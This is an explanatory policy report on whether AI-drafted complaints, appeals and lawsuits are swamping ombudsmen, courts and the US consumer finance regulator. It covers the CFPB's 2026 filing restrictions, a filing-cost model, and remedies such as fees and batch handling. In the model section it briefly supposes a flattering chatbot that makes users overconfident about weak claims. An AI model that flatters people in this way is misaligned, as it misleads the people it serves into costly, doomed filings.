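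The two studies' findings on outcomes may be compatible, though they seem to disagree. Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60 percent of quickly resolved cases without lawyers before ChatGPT and 63 percent afterwards, which they regard as little change. Cohen-Sasson's gap could easily be real and still not show up in these totals. If roughly one complaint in seven has a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

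### Long complaints and invented law

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms without a court, free of charge for consumers. In a February submission to the financial regulator, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35 percent of responses to its initial assessments. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the service did not explain how it had recognized AI.

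Some submissions cited laws or past ombudsman decisions that did not exist. A caseworker has to search longer to conclude that a decision was invented than to confirm a real one. The service also found that heavy users of AI became more entrenched and more often insisted on a final decision by an ombudsman.

The most extreme examples came from professional representatives, who can take up to 30 percent of any award. Some answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing multiple errors. At two minutes a page, a caseworker would need nearly seven hours to read 200 pages, compared with 16 minutes for eight.

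Complaint bodies elsewhere report much the same. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) told Capital Brief that AI-generated complaints sometimes rely on legal arguments that do not apply in Australia (*AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*, 2026). A New Zealand insurance ombudsman has seen complaints of 300 pages, according to Insurance Business' *IFSO warns consumers to verify AI-generated complaint advice*. South Africa's financial ombudsman gets some of 150 or 200 pages, iAfrica reports. These are officials' accounts of striking cases, and none includes an average length or handling time, which would be a better measure of the total burden.

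A complaint can be well founded even if it cites invented law. If Ana's software disputes a debt on her credit report by citing a court case that never happened, the debt may still not be hers. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, tells public authorities that a freedom-of-information request can be valid even if it refers to case law that does not exist. An institution that rejected every claim with a false citation would wrongly refuse many valid ones.

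In March, the Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer called long and inaccurate complaints written with AI an emerging risk but "not yet a major operational issue for the sector" (Harris, 2026, *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*). The service also sees benefits in AI, especially for people who struggle to write or face a language barrier.

Its case numbers support this. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) received 53,600 complaints from April to June, down from 68,000 a year earlier, and closed 51 percent of cases within three months of starting to investigate, up from 46 percent. Complaints fell because a wave of cases about car loan commissions ended. Without hire purchase, the category that includes many of those loans, complaints rose noticeably but not overwhelmingly, from 43,700 to 48,000, or about 10 percent.

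### What else could explain the growth?

AFCA received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent on a year earlier. But over a longer period, complaints have not closely followed the spread of chatbots, based on figures compiled here from AFCA (2023), Martin's *AFCA complaints top 100,000 as advice and insurance issues grow*, and SMS Magazine's *AFCA complaints hit new record* (2026).

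| Year to June | Complaints to AFCA | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 96,987 | +34% |
| 2024 | 104,861 | +8% |
| 2025 | 100,745 | −4% |
| 2026 | 119,949 | +19% |

Something other than AI must have a large influence on these complaint numbers. The largest rise came in the year to June 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only five months into that year, and few people can have been using it to write complaints. Complaints then fell in 2024–25, when many more people had access to better chatbots.

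AFCA itself points to the cost of living and the collapse of two investment funds. The collapses cannot explain much of the latest increase, because complaints about investments and advice account for only about 2,300 of the 19,200 additional complaints. The cost of living could explain more, but if it were the main cause, complaints about financial difficulty would probably have risen faster than complaints overall. They rose slightly more slowly, by 17 percent. AI may therefore have contributed to the increase, but these figures don't show that it did.

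Worse service may also explain the rise in complaints. *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025* (Wood) reports that delays in handling insurance claims were the most common complaint that year, and someone who has waited months for a payout has reason to complain whether or not they use a chatbot. Several causes can also act together. Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50 percent above the same period in 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes this to greater awareness of consumer rights and housing reform as well as AI.

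Complaints about key UK public services were growing long before people could use AI to write them. They rose from 309,758 in 2015–16 to 425,624 in 2023–24, according to figures from the think tank Demos reported in Mason's *Complaints of poor public services soar* (2024). In *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), the law reform charity JUSTICE notes a 30 percent rise in County Court claims since ChatGPT's release, but acknowledges that the rise began from a relative low.

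Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy, makes a similar case about the US courts. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, that household debt has reached a record, and that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The last point does not fit the data well, because people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896 in 2025. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167.

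The critic's argument about enforcement is stronger. In 2025, federal agencies dropped many consumer and civil rights actions, so people who might once have relied on the government had to sue for themselves. This could explain part of that year's jump in the share of cases without a lawyer, but not the earlier growth, since the share had already reached 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024.

They also disagree about why some kinds of cases grew more than others. Shah and Levy found the increase concentrated in areas where many people already managed without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent in areas such as patents. They take this as a sign that AI is helping with simple documents. The critic replies that patent holders and investors are richer, so hardship would produce the same pattern. Both explanations are reasonable, and the court data alone cannot show which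 is right. Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect, but they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

### Claims that people used to give up

AI may also be increasing the number of filings that people should have been making all along. Tomlinson and Meers (2026), in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, quote Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, who expects many more claims because AI can create them for free. Some of those claims will be bad, but others will come from people like Ana who might not have appealed on their own.

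Some public bodies depend on people giving up. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's benefits department bases its budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If software helps the rest to claim, the department will come under strain, but only because it had been saving money it legally owes.

Some of the new cases in US courts may have merit, since settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900 among cases without a lawyer that ended within 180 days. But a defendant may also settle a weak case because fighting it costs more. Outright wins remain very rare, and Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was unclear whether people were getting more access to justice in substance. The new plaintiffs also do not seem to be mainly the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with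 a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

### What data would separate the explanations?

Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaint bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analyzed AI's role. Counting filings alone will not settle the question, because the bodies also need to know how many people could have filed and how many of those who did had valid complaints.

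Suppose Ana's benefits agency refuses or cuts 10,000 benefits a year, receives 1,000 appeals and allows 300 of them. The next year it receives 1,500 appeals. If it also refused or cut 15,000 benefits that year, people are no more likely to appeal than before, and the agency should look at its own decisions first. If it still refused or cut only 10,000, something has made people more likely to appeal. If 450 of the 1,500 appeals succeed, the extra appeals succeed as often as the old ones, and 150 more people get money they were owed. If only 310 succeed, the 500 extra appeals have produced just 10 more successes, and nearly all the extra work was wasted.

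| Main cause | What the agency would probably see |
|---|---|
| Worse decisions or service | More adverse decisions or errors; a steady or rising success rate |
| Economic strain | Faster growth in places and groups under more financial pressure |
| An older trend | Similar growth before and after late 2022 |
| AI helping people with good claims | More appeals per 100 adverse decisions; a steady success rate |
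| AI encouraging weak claims | More appeals per 100 adverse decisions; a falling success rate |

Even these signs can mislead. Economic strain also makes people more willing to appeal, and a success rate can fall because the agency has become stricter or its staff are too rushed to read long letters carefully. The agency could ask a sample of appellants, after their cases close, whether they used AI and whether they would have appealed without it. If it asked earlier, some people might hide their use of AI for fear it would count against them. The agency should also record how long staff spend on each case, because a steady number of appeals can still overwhelm an office if each takes twice as long.

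An experiment would give the clearest answer. An agency could include a link to a free drafting tool in a random half of its refusal letters, then compare how many people in each half appealed, how many won and how much staff time the appeals took. Many people who didn't get the link would use a chatbot anyway, so the difference would probably understate AI's full effect.

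## What did the US consumer finance regulator do about mass complaints?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that regulates lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus. It received roughly 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. In 2026 it responded by adding conditions for filing. The agency publishes detailed figures on the complaints it receives, but they do not show how many came from people with a real grievance.

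### Two ways to contest a debt

Ana's credit report lists a debt that isn't hers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, she can dispute the entry with the credit bureau. The bureau must investigate, usually by asking the furnisher, meaning the lender or debt collector that supplied the entry. The bureau generally has 30 days, plus 15 more if she sends new evidence. It must correct an entry that proves wrong and delete one it cannot verify. If it does not investigate reasonably, she can sue.

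She can also complain through the CFPB's portal. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company, which chooses a category for its answer (CFPB, *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints*, 2025). The CFPB does not decide who is right. "Closed with non-monetary relief" covers corrections to a credit report, and "closed with explanation" means that the company changed nothing. A company can also give an administrative response, which returns the complaint without addressing its substance. Companies have 15 days to answer, or up to 60 if they need longer.

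A 2003 amendment connects the two procedures. If Ana complains about an error that she appears to have disputed already, the CFPB must forward her complaint to the nationwide credit bureau involved (Equifax, Experian or TransUnion), which must review whether it met its legal duties. The amendment does not cover people who complain without disputing first, but the CFPB expected credit bureaus to investigate those complaints as if they were disputes, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Ana could therefore skip the dispute and still get an investigation, and the CFPB would receive a copy of the answer.

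### Several totals for 2025

Published totals for 2025 differ because they measure different things. The first three in this table come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), and the last is a count of complaints in the public database by the National Consumer Law Center (2026), a nonprofit that represents low-income consumers.

| Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 5.81 million | All complaints the CFPB received about credit reports and other consumer reports, such as background checks |
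| 5.32 million | Those it sent to companies |
| 5.10 million | Those about Equifax, Experian and TransUnion |
| 4.96 million | Those in the public database, which omits complaints that companies returned as fraudulent or unauthorized |

In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB gave the total as "more than five million" and reported an increase of more than 3,700 percent since 2019. It probably meant the 5.81 million figure, the only total that fits that increase.

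These totals count complaints, not people. One online form can name up to four companies, and the CFPB counts a complaint for each. If Ana complains about the debt collector and all three credit bureaus, she adds four complaints to the total. The 5.81 million complaints could have come from as few as 1.45 million forms, and some people filed repeatedly.

AI did not start this growth. Complaints rose more than sixfold between 2019 and 2022, to over 978,000, and ChatGPT was released only in the last weeks of 2022. Complaints grew by about a third in 2023, then roughly doubled in each of the next two years, to 2.7 million in 2024 and 5.81 million in 2025. AI may have contributed to these doublings, but something else was driving complaints up at a similar average rate before ChatGPT's release.

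### Who is filing?

The credit bureaus blame credit repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit reports. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes firms that charge a subscription fee and use bots and standard wording to get accurate entries removed. This can work because the credit bureau must investigate each challenge and must delete an old debt that the lender doesn't confirm, even if the customer owes the money. In a January letter, the credit bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association (2026), asked the CFPB to block bots and credit repair firms from filing complaints for many people at once.

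The National Consumer Law Center replies that credit reports are full of errors. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission found a verified error in the reports of one in five consumers, and for one in twenty it was serious enough to make credit more expensive or unavailable. With so many people affected, a small rise in the share who complain would produce a very large number of complaints. This explains how there could be so many valid complaints, but not why the number grew, since the center notes that studies in 2021 and 2024 found similar error rates. Something must have made people, or firms acting for them, more likely to file.

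The CFPB's list of causes includes credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge their followers to complain, new businesses that dispute accurate entries to raise credit scores, and AI tools "that may act as an individual's agent". The agency did not estimate how many complaints each produced. It had made a stronger claim in its annual report, that AI was helping "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints, but its only evidence was that the technology and the complaints had grown at the same time.

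The agency also had a reason to want fewer complaints. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that the CFPB called its system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" while a staffing proposal would cut its complaint team by 40 percent from its size in early 2025. Even so, the CFPB forwarded 97 percent of the complaints it sent to companies in 2025 within a day. Most of the work fell on the companies, and by mid-2025 each of the three credit bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer. They also used standard wording, and the CFPB found that one bureau had sent nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times.

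### What the 3 percent figure measures

The National Consumer Law Center's main evidence against the credit bureaus is that companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorized third parties. CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2025) shows that companies gave administrative responses to the same share of complaints across all products, 84,300 of the 2.83 million sent to them. But companies also used these responses for duplicates, lawsuits, fraud and people they had no record of, so unauthorized third parties can account for only part of the 3 percent.

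The figure also leaves out much of what the credit bureaus object to. If Ana hires a credit repair firm to challenge every bad entry, the firm is authorized, however weak the challenges are. Under federal law, a "consumer" who may complain to the CFPB includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. If the firm logs in as Ana and doesn't mention itself, the credit bureau sees only her name, as it would if her software agent filed the complaint. The flag works best on third parties that disclose their role or make an obvious mistake.

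The CFPB also stops some complaints before any company can flag them. It found 8 percent of all complaints in 2024 "not actionable". It has said that it sends credit bureaus fewer complaints than it receives largely because of its efforts against third parties that hide their role or otherwise misuse the portal. The 3 percent figure excludes the complaints it stops.

In 2025, companies returned 63,200 complaints across all products as coming from unauthorized third parties, about 1 percent of those sent to them. They returned another 469,800, about 8 percent, for suspected fraud. One nationwide credit bureau made more than 90 percent of these returns. The three nationwide bureaus hold files on largely the same people, so either this one caught fraud that the others missed or it was quicker to label complaints as suspected fraud.

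In 2022, the CFPB criticized the credit bureaus for using "speculative criteria" to decide that third parties had sent complaints. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, reports that the bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases. The CFPB has acknowledged that this causes difficulty when people draft complaints with ChatGPT. A true complaint could be wrongly refused because hundreds of strangers had used the same chatbot.

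The 3 percent rate for 2024 and the higher rate for 2025 are therefore not estimates of how many complaints lack merit. To find out, the CFPB could contact a random sample of the people named in complaints, ask whether they approved the filing, and check the disputed entries against the lenders' records.

### Did the extra complaints fix anything?

The three credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. The table compares these figures with the number of complaints about the bureaus.

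| | Complaints about the three credit bureaus | Closed with non-monetary relief | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 million | 1.3 million | 52% |
| 2025 | 5.1 million | 2.1 million | 41% |
| Increase | 2.6 million | 0.8 million | 31% |

The number of complaints that led to relief rose by 800,000, so the additional complaints were probably not all spurious. But the share that led to relief fell, which suggests that the additional complaints were weaker on average or more often repeats of earlier ones.

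Both conclusions depend on how companies labeled their answers. The CFPB found that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief, so a change in labeling could account for part of the rise. But when companies chose the wrong category, they most often recorded an explanation although the consumer had received relief, which understated how often consumers got relief.

Relief doesn't prove that an entry was wrong, either. A credit bureau may delete a real debt because the lender never replied, and some credit repair customers are paying for that outcome. The CFPB nevertheless described the changes as updates to and deletions of "inaccurate" entries. If that is right, complaints through the portal led to corrections on a large scale in the same year that fictitious claims had supposedly overwhelmed it.

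### Warning pages and a 45-day wait

The Consumer Data Industry Association sent its letter on January 27, 2026. Eight days later, the CFPB began putting warning pages in front of its complaint form, and soon there were three. The first tells consumers, in capital letters, that they must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). They may complain once the dispute is over or more than 45 days have passed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Soliciting Comments on How to Improve Consumer Response Intake Form* (2026). If they complain sooner, the CFPB may stop processing the complaint.

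Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* reports that filers must also attest that their information is true and that they have already disputed the matter. The second statement is the main addition, since the old form already asked filers to affirm that their complaint was true. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026), filers see the pages first even when their complaint is about a mortgage or debt collection.

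The center argues that the CFPB has no legal basis for requiring a dispute first. The 2010 law that created the portal requires the CFPB to accept complaints and does not mention earlier disputes. The 2003 amendment determines which complaints the CFPB must forward, not who may complain. The CFPB replies that credit repair firms and some individuals were using the portal to get around the dispute procedure. The center seems to have the better reading of the text, but it made its argument in written comments on the form, and those comments could not lead to a binding decision.

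Disputing first is often good advice, whether or not the law requires it. It gives Ana the right to sue over a poor investigation, and the credit bureau has less time to answer a dispute than a complaint. But the requirement could still delay her. If she disputes the debt on December 7 and sends more evidence later, the credit bureau may take until January 21. If it refuses to correct the entry and she complains to the CFPB that day, the credit bureau can take up to 60 more days, until March 22, to give a final answer. Before February 2026, she could have sent the dispute and the complaint together and had both answers by February 5.

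Some people cannot meet the condition. In 2025, 15,868 complaints were about difficulty submitting a dispute or getting information about one by phone. Other people have problems that a dispute cannot solve. About 30 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 concerned improper use of a report, such as a company looking at it without a valid reason. The 45-day condition applies to complaints about inaccurate information, but someone who reads the attestation could easily conclude that she may not complain about anything else.

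### The June changes

On June 24, the CFPB announced a second group of changes, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) calls among the most significant since the complaint portal opened in 2011. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. Third parties must disclose their involvement, and the form has new categories for their relationship to the consumer. The agency also plans to check that addresses are valid.

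These changes affect different filers in different ways. The table assumes that the software agent files with Ana's consent.

| Change | Impostor | Credit repair firm | Ana's software agent | Person without a mobile phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning pages | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | May give up, as others may |
| Attestation | Stopped only by fear of prosecution | Stopped only by fear of prosecution | Not stopped, but Ana should make the statement herself | Stopped if she could not file a dispute |
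| Dispute first | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed, with a second procedure to complete |
| Email and phone verification | Kept out of Ana's account, but may open another in her name | Slowed, since it needs phone numbers or its customers' help | Needs Ana to pass on a code or share her messages | Cannot open an online account; may call or write |
| Third-party disclosure | Not stopped if he lies | Stopped only if it is honest and the company rejects its authority | Operator must disclose its role | Must name anyone who files for her |
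| Address check (planned) | Stopped if he invents an address | Stopped if it uses bad addresses | Not stopped | May have trouble if she also lacks a fixed address |

Phone verification is the most useful protection against Ana's former partner. If he knows only her email password, he can no longer get into her CFPB account. But he could open a new account in her name with his own number, and the credit bureau would then have to notice that the number didn't match its records.

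The dispute-first rule may even favor filers who use software. Ana has to remember to come back after 45 days, whereas a software agent can schedule her complaint when it sends the dispute. A credit repair firm can do this for thousands of customers. The rule therefore screens for persistence, which is easy to automate and has little to do with whether the debt is really Ana's.

Disclosure is a reasonable demand, but the CFPB did not say what proof of authority a company must accept. If Ana's operator identifies itself, the credit bureau may question its authority and return the complaint, which gives the operator a reason not to identify itself. California's rules for authorized agents at least specify what proof a business may request. The CFPB is preparing guidance for adult children, military spouses and other authorized representatives, which may also help operators.

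The new login does not completely exclude people without a mobile phone, who can still file by telephone or post, but 98 percent of complaints in 2024 came through the website. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency and might be expected to welcome fewer complaints, said in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that more authentication would deter legitimate complaints without meaningfully reducing frivolous ones. Joann Needleman, an industry lawyer, answered that real disputes were already getting lost among duplicates. Both the login and the duplicates could keep real disputes from getting attention.

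The trade group had asked the CFPB to limit complaints from one internet address and from one phone number, but the CFPB announced neither limit. The address limit would have affected people who file from libraries and shelters, and the phone limit would have affected families who share a phone. The group also suggested letting organizations register if they had a legitimate need to file for many people. An operator with six hundred honest customers might have welcomed that option, but the CFPB did not take it up.

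### Letting credit bureaus return complaints

The CFPB is also considering letting credit bureaus return a complaint if the consumer has not disputed the entry first. This could matter more than any of the other changes. It would make the outcome depend on the bureaus' records, which often differ from what consumers report.

Since 2020, about 90 percent of consumers complaining about errors or poor investigations have said that they had already disputed the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37 percent of cases and TransUnion in about 30 percent. Experian's confirmation rate rose in 2024 to match the share of consumers reporting an earlier dispute, and then usually exceeded it. Differences in record-keeping probably contribute to this gap between the credit bureaus. Some consumers, or firms filing for them, may have falsely claimed an earlier dispute,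 but that would not easily explain why Experian confirmed nearly all the disputes and the other two bureaus a minority.

If Equifax could return every complaint for which it had no record of a dispute, it could return at least 53 of every 100, even though the consumers said they had disputed the entries. Ana could reduce this risk by keeping the dispute's tracking number and attaching it to her complaint. Her software agent could do this automatically, but someone who disputed by phone might have no number to attach.

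The agency is also exploring a response category for users who appear to abuse the process. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the agency has not explained how it would tell abuse from legitimate advocacy on behalf of many people. A victim of identity theft may have to contest dozens of fraudulent accounts, and her complaints could look to a computer much like those of a credit repair firm.

### Less evidence for outsiders

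The CFPB's June statement gave no complaint totals for the months since February, so it does not show whether the warnings reduced filings. Even a large fall would be hard to interpret, because it could mean fewer impostors or fewer consumers willing to complain. A rising share of complaints that led to relief would suggest that the new conditions had mainly stopped weak complaints. But the agency has also given companies new instructions on what counts as relief, so later shares will not be directly comparable with those for 2024 and 2025.

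In August, the CFPB stopped publishing the descriptions consumers write in their complaints and its charts of the complaint data. It argued that the descriptions were unverified, gave only one side and could unfairly damage companies' reputations. Older descriptions remain in its public records collection. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes using such descriptions to investigate companies. If the CFPB had kept publishing them, researchers could also have searched new descriptions for repeated wording or signs of AI writing, as Cohen-Sasson did with court complaints, to test the agency's claims about who was filing.

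## How can institutions handle mass filings without shutting people out?

The CFPB responded to millions of complaints by making people do more before they could file. Institutions can introduce measures like these quickly, but they help only if most of the people who give up have weak claims. A simple model shows when that is likely.

### Who files when filing is cheap?

Suppose 1,000 people each have a claim worth $200, and their chances of success range evenly from 0 to 1. Each person files if their chance of success multiplied by $200 exceeds the cost of filing.

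Suppose 1,000 people each have a $200 claim, their chances of winning are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they file only if the expected payout exceeds the cost of filing. If filing takes an evening of work worth $120, the 400 people with a chance above 0.6 file, because 0.6 × $200 = $120. If a software agent cuts the cost to $10, the 950 people with a chance above 0.05 file. A $50 fee would raise the total cost to $60 and the threshold to 0.3, so 700 people would file.

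The institution could also refund the fee to winners. A person with chance *p* then pays $10 whatever happens and loses the $50 only if her claim fails. She files when

200*p* > 10 + 50(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above 0.24, so 760 people file.

| Cost of filing | Lowest chance at which people file | Filings | Successful filings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 of effort | 0.60 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
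| $10 of effort | 0.05 | 950 | 499 | 52.5% |
| $10 of effort and a $50 fee | 0.30 | 700 | 455 | 65% |
| $10 of effort and a $50 fee, refunded to winners | 0.24 | 760 | 471 | 62% |

Easier filing adds 550 filings, and 179 of them succeed. The success rate falls sharply, but those 179 people had valid claims they would otherwise have given up. The ordinary fee then deters 250 filings, including 44 that would have succeeded. The refundable fee deters 190, including 28 valid ones, so it screens out weak claims slightly more accurately.

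Schmitz and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why they expect AI to increase filings. They concede that individuals rarely calculate like this, but the model often describes a whole population fairly well. For example, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent.

The effect of a fee also depends on what is at stake. If Ana's appeal could restore $4,800, a total cost of $60 would deter her only if her chance of winning were below 1.25 percent. The same cost would deter anyone with a $50 claim, however strong.

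### People who cannot pay or misjudge their chances

In the model, everyone can pay $50 up front. Suppose instead that one person in five cannot. A refund does not help them, because it arrives after the case is over. The fee then shuts out 152 of the 760 people who would otherwise file, including 94 who would have won. The institution could instead charge $50 only to people who lose. This gives the same threshold of 0.24 without requiring money in advance, although someone living on benefits may not dare to take the risk. It could also waive the fee for people with low incomes, but they would then have to fill in another form.

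Another assumption in the model is that people know their chances. Suppose a flattering chatbot makes everyone 20 percentage points too optimistic. With the ordinary $50 fee, people now file if their true chance is above 0.1, so 900 file instead of 700. By contrast, a cautious person who believes their chance is 0.2 when it is really 0.5 would not file. The fee partly selects for confidence, and a chatbot can make people with bad claims confident as easily as people with good ones.

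In 2013 the British government began charging workers up to £1,200 to bring a claim in an employment tribunal, and claims fell by about two thirds. The UK Supreme Court noted in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) that the success rate had also fallen, when it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims. This happened even though tribunals could order a losing employer to repay the fee. The court ruled the fees unlawful because they prevented people from getting justice.

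### Four ways to respond

Schmitz and colleagues sort possible government responses into four groups. Governments had responded explicitly to 56 percent of the 84 suspected floods in their study, although often only by publishing guidance on AI use. The counts below can overlap because a government may respond in several ways. The ratings in the middle columns combine Schmitz and colleagues' assessment with the filing-cost model.

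| Response | Cases | Does it reduce or absorb numerous filings? | Does it help with long filings? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add friction, such as fees, appointments or caps on filings | 14 (17%) | Yes | Hardly | Shuts out poorer and less digitally skilled people |
| Cut the benefit, such as lower awards or fines for losing | No count | Only a little, if filing is almost free | No | Takes money from people with valid claims |
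| Redesign the service, such as structured forms or automatic payments | 13 (15%) | Yes | Yes, if short answers replace free text | Slow and expensive |
| Use AI in processing | 21 (25%) | Yes | Yes | Errors, and legal limits on automated decisions |

Cutting the benefit is a poor way to reduce filings when filing is cheap. If the government cut the value of the claim in the model to $100, 900 people would still file at a cost of $10 each. The cut would deter 50 people and halve what everyone else could win.

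Friction does little to limit the length of filings, because an eighty-page appeal is no harder or more expensive to send than a two-page one. Some kinds of friction also become less effective as software improves, as CAPTCHAs have. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, so a benefits agency may not be able to charge one.

Even so, governments under pressure are likely to make filing harder. Japanese officials could quickly block submissions to a public consultation from particular internet addresses, whereas a major redesign can take years. All 13 redesigns in the dataset were small changes, such as a South Korean service for checking whether a case number is real. Schmitz and colleagues say the responses so far appear effective, but they did not measure the results.

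They recommend that governments find their most exposed services before a surge begins and connect those services to digital identity systems. An agency could then limit how often each person files. A limit of one open appeal per decision would not hinder Ana, but a limit of five complaints a year could shut out an identity theft victim with dozens of false debts. The agency would also need another way to identify people without a digital identity.

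### Mass arbitration

Mass filings can be expensive when the recipient pays the fees, as US companies learned from arbitration, a private alternative to court. Many consumer and employment contracts require arbitration and forbid class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone affected. Companies often agreed to pay most of the fees, which cost them little while few people filed. But in the late 2010s, law firms began recruiting thousands of claimants and filing all their cases together.

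In *Abernathy v. DoorDash* (2020), a federal judge ordered the food delivery company to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. At $1,900 a case, its initial fees came to about $9.5 million. Amazon faced more than 75,000 arbitration demands and in 2021 dropped its arbitration requirement, which let customers sue in court instead. Fees this large pressure a company to settle whether or not the claims are good, although the company itself chose the rule that everyone must file separately.

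The American Arbitration Association, which administers many of these cases, changed its rules in 2024. A group of 25 or more similar demands now starts with a flat fee of $8,125 for the company and $3,125 for the claimants together. The claimants' lawyers must affirm that the details of each case are accurate. A single arbitrator can decide preliminary disputes, such as whether the claimants have met the filing requirements, before the larger fees fall due. This reduces the pressure on companies to settle while keeping the fee per claimant low.

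Some companies preferred to have the cases heard in batches. Verizon's contract allowed only ten at a time. In *MacClelland v. Cellco Partnership* (2022), a judge calculated that 2,712 claimants might need about 156 years to finish, and refused to enforce Verizon's arbitration agreement. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), an appeals court rejected rules that could bind people to the results of test cases they had taken no part in.

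If 600 appeals raise the same legal question, a benefits agency could decide ten of them first as test cases and apply the answer to the rest. To make this fairer, it would need to set a deadline for deciding each of the other 590 appeals and give each person a chance to explain why her case is different.

### Mass comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, received about 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student used software to submit 7.7 million under invented names, and a campaign funded by broadband companies submitted 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had never agreed.

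The agency repealed the rules in December 2017. US agencies must consider the significant points that commenters raise, but they do not count comments as votes, so they can use software to group identical comments and answer the shared argument once. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended using such software and letting people disown comments that others had submitted in their names.

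Grouping consultation responses works because an argument about a general rule is equally good whether one person or a million people make it. German and Japanese authorities have also dismissed responses in batches, according to Schmitz and colleagues. Identical text means much less in appeals, because 600 people may send the same paragraph about a miscalculated income and each be owed a different amount. An agency can group their letters to find a common error in its decisions, but it still has to decide each case separately.

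### Firms that profit from filing

In the Netherlands, municipalities value homes each year for property tax, and an owner who objects successfully can get a contribution toward the cost of professional help. Firms made a business of objecting for owners for free and keeping the contribution. A law in force since 2024 generally cut these contributions to a quarter or less and required them to be paid into the owner's bank account. Owners can still object, and the municipality must still correct a wrong valuation.

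This approach is better targeted than a fee because it reduces the firm's profit rather than the owner's right. But it may become less effective as filing gets cheaper. Suppose a successful objection earned a firm €600 and one in ten succeeded, so that each objection filed was worth €60 on average. Cutting the contribution to €150 would reduce that average to €15. A firm that spends €40 on staff time for each objection would stop, while a firm that spends €5 on software would carry on.

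The reform also does not affect owners who write their own objections with a chatbot. Schmitz and colleagues list Dutch valuation objections among the more severe cases of AI-related strain, but they do not separate the firms' effect from that of individual owners.

Paying the principal instead of the operator is useful beyond property tax. An operator that must collect its share from Ana has to tell her it filed, and she can then object if she never wanted the filing. But some people will keep the money without paying the operator, and honest operators may stop taking small cases.

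### Charging for information requests

Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions. Opposition politicians and independents attacked the plan as undemocratic. Schmitz and colleagues mention these fees as an example of an effective response, but elsewhere say only that the government has considered them. They give no figures on how a fee affected Australian requests.

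Ireland offers firmer evidence of what such a fee can do. In 2003 it introduced a €15 charge for requests that did not concern the requester's own data, and by early 2004 these requests had fallen by about three quarters, according to the country's information commissioner. The charge reduced the workload, but the drop does not show that the deterred requests were frivolous. Ireland abolished the charge in 2014.

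The filing-cost model is a poor guide here because it counts only a request's value to the sender. A journalist may gain little personally from a document that exposes a dangerous hospital, while thousands of patients benefit. A fee deters her as readily as it deters someone whose software asks 200 agencies for the same spreadsheet out of curiosity. A charge that began with, say, the twentieth request in a month would affect the curious requester much more than the journalist, provided the agency could tell who was asking.

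### Must an institution answer everything?

Public bodies cannot discard filings just because they are long or machine-written. Etherington (2026), in *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*, explains that UK regulators must investigate fairly and give reasons for their decisions. They must consider every submission but need not answer every point in it, and they can concentrate on the main dispute and the evidence relevant to it.

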